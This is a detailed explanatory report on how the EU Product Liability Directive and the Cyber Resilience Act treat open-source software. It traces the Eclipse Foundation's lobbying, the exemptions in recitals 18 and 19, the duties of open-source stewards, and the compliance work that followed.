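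The directive covers AI systems on the same terms as other software. Under recital 13, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, a claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. The exemption for non-commercial open source also applies to AI. EU lawmakers have also considered separate liability rules for AI, but in October 2026 they were divided over whether to revive them, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

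Milinkovich was right to distinguish the PLD from the CRA, but a breach of the CRA can affect liability under the PLD. Article 10 of the PLD requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. A manufacturer that ignored the CRA could therefore be fined and also find it harder to defend itself against an injured customer.

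### National laws and the deadline of 9 December 2026

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. As Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, the original text referred to products placed on the market after 9 December. Neither directive would have covered products first supplied on that day, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026.

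A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many member states were late. In August 2026, Reed Smith, a law firm, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, including Belgium, where the Eclipse Foundation has its seat. Seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

German law would govern a typical claim against BigCo, and the Bundestag has since voted to modernise the country's product liability rules. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the vote for 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed. According to heise's *Update for liability law*, the government's draft kept the exemption for non-commercial open source. PwC's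 *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* adds that a manufacturer that integrates such software would be liable for its defects, as in recital 15.

Austria was further behind. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the public consultation on Austria's draft had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company or foundation. The older national law still applies for the time being, and it usually does not explicitly cover software or exempt open source.

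## April 2023 to September 2026: the open letters, the compromise and the law in practice

In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation began to campaign jointly with other organisations. Its *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) appeared on 17 April. Twelve organisations signed it, including Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and OpenForum Europe. The letter has 13 signature lines because the Finnish centre COSS appears twice.

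The signatories wrote that open source made up more than 70% of the software in digital products in Europe, and that the EU was about to regulate it without an in-depth consultation. They asked lawmakers to recognise the particular characteristics of open source, consult the community during the negotiations, allow for its varied development practices and set up a permanent channel for dialogue. None of these requests concerned a specific clause, so even a lawmaker who agreed with all of them would not have known what to change in the draft. But keeping the requests general probably made it easier to unite business associations, whose members sell services around open source, with foundations that give software away.

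The signatories also offered to send a delegation. In heise's October interview, *Open Source* (2023), Milinkovich said no official delegation had met the Commission, although there had been many other discussions. He felt officials were listening but was not sure they understood.

Some members of Parliament were already drafting amendments. On 26 April, Melchior and two colleagues proposed moving the exemption into Article 2 and making manufacturers responsible for the open-source components they used (*Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*, 2023). However, the exemption would have ended once the developer "or a third-party" agreed to provide technical support. NLnet Labs would have gained little from this, and a project might have lost its exemption because a stranger had signed a support contract.

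### Three texts on open source

Parliament's industry committee and the Council both settled their positions on 19 July 2023. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council ready to start interinstitutional negotiations* gives the committee vote as 61 to 1, with 10 abstentions. Negotiators then had three versions of the open-source rules:

| | Commission (September 2022) | Parliament's committee (July 2023) | Council (July 2023) |
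|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops and finances the software | Unclear | Relevant: company control and recurring company donations suggest commercial activity | Irrelevant |
| Paid support | Any charge may suggest commercial activity | Only charges above cost | Charges above cost, or made for profit |
| Online code repositories | Not mentioned in recital 10 | Hosting alone is not supply | Covered only if they supply software commercially |

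The committee's text, which the European Parliament (2023) published on 26 July, required each product to be assessed separately, considering both how it was developed and how it was supplied. If no single company controlled what went into the code, that suggested the project was non-commercial. But a project was generally commercial if its main contributors were company employees and they or their employers could decide which changes to accept. An Eclipse project run by employees of several competing companies could fit both descriptions, and the committee did not say which should prevail.

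The industry committee also treated recurring donations from companies as a sign of commercial activity. This might have included the annual dues of the Foundation's members, although dues pay for membership and are not obviously donations. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2023) objected that regular corporate donations or employee contributions could turn non-profit work into a commercial activity. It preferred the position of Parliament's internal market committee, which had voted for stronger protection of developers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also thought the industry committee had in some cases made the rules for open source worse.

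The Council of the European Union took the opposite approach. Under recital 10 of its text, authorities were to ignore the circumstances in which a product was developed and how the development was financed. This removed two of Milinkovich's grounds for concluding in January that the Foundation's activity was commercial, namely its business membership and the salaried developers who write much of the code. The recital did not address regular releases or business users, and it added an undefined "intention to monetise" as a sign of commercial activity.

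### The letter of September 2023

The Foundation's next joint letter was much more specific. The Eclipse Foundation's *The CRA should support open practices of open source* (2023) appeared on 21 September, when the trilogue was about to start. Its signatories warned against adopting the Commission's proposal or Parliament's position as they stood, and did not include the Council's text in that warning. They made three requests:

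- If software under the governance of a non-profit fell within the law, only the businesses that supplied it commercially should be legally responsible, and not the non-profit that gave it away.
- Non-profits should be free to coordinate the compliance work with companies.
- The open-source community should be able to reuse the CE marking and the compliance work that companies had managed.

The signatories, who in April had asked lawmakers to listen, now said who should carry the duties. Under their first request, a company selling a device that ran Oniro would have been responsible for the operating system, rather than the Foundation. The third request was harder to grant, because someone would have to answer for mistakes when others reused the mark. A company would also have less reason to be the first to pay for the work if its competitors could then use it for free.

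In the October interview, Milinkovich told heise that the Council's version would be "mostly okay" for open source. He expected either of the other two versions to significantly harm European companies, and repeated his February prediction that many open-source providers would forbid the use of their code in Europe. The texts support his preference for the Council's version, but not necessarily his prediction. He said he would still have moved the Foundation to Brussels had he known about the CRA, because the move had attracted many projects and members.

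### The agreement and recital 18

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement at the end of November 2023. OpenForum Europe welcomed it on 4 December but warned that the CRA remained a challenge for businesses that make money from open-source software. On 19 December, Milinkovich (2023) wrote in *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act* that the revised law appeared to "largely exclude the open source community from its scope".

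The main provision is recital 18 of the final regulation, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in full. It contains these rules:

- How a product was developed or financed does not decide whether its supply is commercial.
- Supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer does not monetise it.
- A component that other manufacturers will build into their products is covered only if its original manufacturer monetises it.
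- Neither money nor code from companies makes a project commercial by itself, and neither do regular releases.
- Development by a non-profit is not commercial if the organisation must use all earnings after costs for non-profit objectives.
- People and companies that contribute code to a project for which they are not responsible have no duties.

Negotiators thus took the Council's approach and went further. The sentence on regular releases answers one of Milinkovich's January arguments almost exactly. The recital does not mention quality or business users, but these matter much less when the test is whether the publisher makes money from the software.

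According to Mitchell's *Free and Open in the Latest Draft of the EU Cyber Resilience* (2024), the compromise text of 20 December did not treat a support fee as a sign of commercial activity if the fee only recovered actual costs. Bögel had suggested this distinction at FOSDEM in February. The distinction helps NLnet Labs, which can also rely on the rule for non-profits if its statutes meet the condition on earnings.

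The exemption is still in a recital, a weakness that OpenForum Europe had criticised in January 2023. Lawmakers moved the equivalent exemption in the PLD into an article but did not do so in the CRA. A court would therefore start with the general test of commercial activity and use recital 18 to interpret it. The detailed wording makes it unlikely that a court would read the Foundation's position unfavourably, though "monetise" remains undefined.

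### Stewards

Lawmakers created the role of open-source software steward, which individuals cannot hold, because only exempting foundations would have left no organisation with any duties for the free software on which many products depend. Article 3(14) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to give systematic and sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities, and which ensures their viability.

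Prighter's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 19* gives examples of such support, including hosting code, running development platforms and governing projects. The Foundation does all of these. Companies can also be stewards of software they do not monetise.

Article 24, reproduced in Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, imposes three kinds of duty:

1. A steward must write and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and explains how developers document, fix and share information about vulnerabilities.
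2. It must cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product law, and give them the documented policy on a reasoned request.
3. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the product. It must also report severe security incidents, and inform users of them, if they affect systems that it provides for development, such as build servers.

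Stewards do not carry out conformity assessments or sign declarations of conformity, and recital 19 forbids them to affix the CE mark. Lawmakers gave the Foundation most of what it had asked for about responsibility in September, but not a CE mark that open-source projects could reuse.

Article 71 brought forward Article 14, which contains the manufacturers' reporting duties, to 11 September 2026, but not Article 24, which applies those duties to stewards. On this wording, stewards need not report until 11 December 2027.

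Lawmakers also meant to protect stewards from fines, but the published Article 64(10) mistakenly exempted them only from those in "paragraphs 3 to 9". This left out paragraph 2, which sets the highest fines. Springlex's *Article 64 Penalties* (2024) shows that paragraph 2 also covers failures to report under Article 14. In July 2025, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the reference to "paragraphs 2 to 9". An authority can still order a steward to correct a breach, but it cannot fine the steward.

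### One library and who is responsible for it

Suppose the Eclipse Foundation publishes a free library for reading sensor data. A member company sells a factory-monitoring program that contains the library, and the company's employees regularly contribute code to the library.

The Foundation is the library's steward because recital 19 treats a component as intended for commercial use when manufacturers that integrate it contribute regularly to its development. It is not the manufacturer because it does not monetise the library. As steward, it needs a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities. The company has no obligations merely for contributing code.

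However, the company sells the program, so it is a manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product, including the library. It must assess the risks, exercise due diligence on the library, list the components, complete the conformity assessment and affix the CE mark. It must also provide security updates, generally for at least five years. If it finds a flaw in the library, it must report the flaw to the maintainers and share any fix it writes.

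If attackers exploit a flaw in the library to break into the program, the company must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 the Foundation must also report the flaw, to the extent that it is involved in the library's development. If the attackers instead break into the Foundation's build servers and the incident is severe, the Foundation must report it and inform affected users.

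If the company also sells a paid edition of the library under its own name, it becomes the manufacturer of that edition, while the Foundation remains the steward of the free one. In October 2025, Milinkovich gave the analyst firm RedMonk the similar example of Red Hat, which is the manufacturer of its commercial Linux system and, in his view, the steward of the free Fedora project.

A hospital that downloads the library directly from the Foundation has no manufacturer to turn to, and nobody affixes a CE mark to the library. The Open Source Initiative's proposal of early 2023 had the same gap. Lawmakers accepted this gap and relied on the steward's policy to reduce the risk.

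### Guidance and attestations

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. According to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), this duty covers products that were already on the market. The remaining duties, including those of stewards, apply from 11 December 2027.

At FOSDEM, Bögel had promised guidance once the law was in force. The Commission published a draft on 3 March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July, after a public consultation (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The guidance is non-binding and includes 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

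Sorena, a compliance vendor, reports that under the draft a non-profit could monetise its open-source software directly, for example through a partnership with a search engine, and still not count as commercial if it used its earnings for non-profit objectives. A project funded only by voluntary donations was also unlikely to be covered. The final guidance confirms that freely available open-source software is generally exempt unless someone markets it commercially, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*.

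The Commission left open whether organisations that give a project only incidental support count as stewards. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* complains that the Commission did not exempt them. The definition of a steward requires sustained support, which should exclude most of them. The question matters little to the Foundation, which is a steward on any reading of the definition.

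Security attestations are less advanced. Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or third parties assess open-source software against some or all of the CRA's requirements. A manufacturer could use the result in its own due diligence, which would achieve part of what the Foundation had wanted from a reusable CE mark. But the article sets no deadline, and the Commission mentioned no such programme when it announced its guidance in July 2026.

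Milinkovich told RedMonk that the Foundation had funding to work out what an attestation should contain. He did not know whether projects should give attestations away or charge manufacturers for them. Charging would bring in money from the companies that benefit, but it might count as monetising the software. The rule on non-profit earnings would probably protect the Foundation, but it would not protect a small company that maintains a free library.

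### The Foundation's compliance work

Milinkovich described the early draft to RedMonk as a "near-death experience" for open source and the final law as a "workable piece of legislation". By then the Foundation was helping others comply with it. It hosts the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which brings foundations and manufacturers together. The group had more than 60 members in June 2026, according to *The Eclipse Foundation and the ORC Working Group launch ORC Learning Hub* (Loungou, 2026). It offers free training and, with funding from the Foundation, maintains a public collection of questions and answers about the law.

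On 10 September 2026, the day before reporting began, the Foundation released a free toolkit for small firms and open-source projects. *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) describes services that help a firm assess its readiness, list the components in its software, match them with known vulnerabilities and record its decisions. The EU funded the project, OCCTET, and its developers tested the tools on all the Foundation's projects. The toolkit eases two tasks that worried Milinkovich in January 2023, listing components and monitoring them, but someone still has to judge whether a vulnerability affects a particular product and then fix it.

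Early users often had security measures in place but lacked the documentation to prove it. Documentation was the part of compliance that Aertsen had objected to.

### What manufacturers can ask of unpaid projects

Many companies do not yet know what the law requires. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a Linux Foundation survey of 843 people in early 2026, found that 66% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the CRA, up from 62% a year earlier. The rise may only reflect a broader sample. Lawson recruited respondents through the Linux Foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media, so awareness among software companies in general could be even lower. Only 28 stewards took part, which is too few to show much about foundations.

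The answers from manufacturers matter more for unpaid projects. About half of the manufacturers (51%) relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes, and only 32% produced component lists for all their products. Published vulnerabilities in more than 14,000 open-source projects rose by 394% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Lawson suggests better automated scanning, analysis by AI tools and checks prompted by the CRA as possible causes. If companies wait for the projects to deal with these reports, much of the work will fall on people the law exempts.

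Some companies have already tried to pass on their duties. Milinkovich told RedMonk that the Eclipse Foundation and other foundations were receiving emails that demanded their plans for CRA compliance, two years before the law applied in full. He did not intend to meet these demands. A manufacturer may ask a project for a component list or a security statement, but the CRA does not oblige the project to provide either. Even a steward, which must give its documentation to the authorities, has no duty to give it to the companies that use its software. A company that wants more must offer something in return, usually money or programmers.

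Otherwise it can maintain its own copy of the code, known as a fork. Milinkovich expects this to cost more in the long run than working with the original project, and he hopes the difference will lead companies to support the projects they use. Lawson estimates that organisations maintain 86 private forks on average, at a labour cost of about $258,000 per release cycle. This cost is a strong reason to return changes to the original projects, though part of the saving would come from leaving more of the work to their maintainers.
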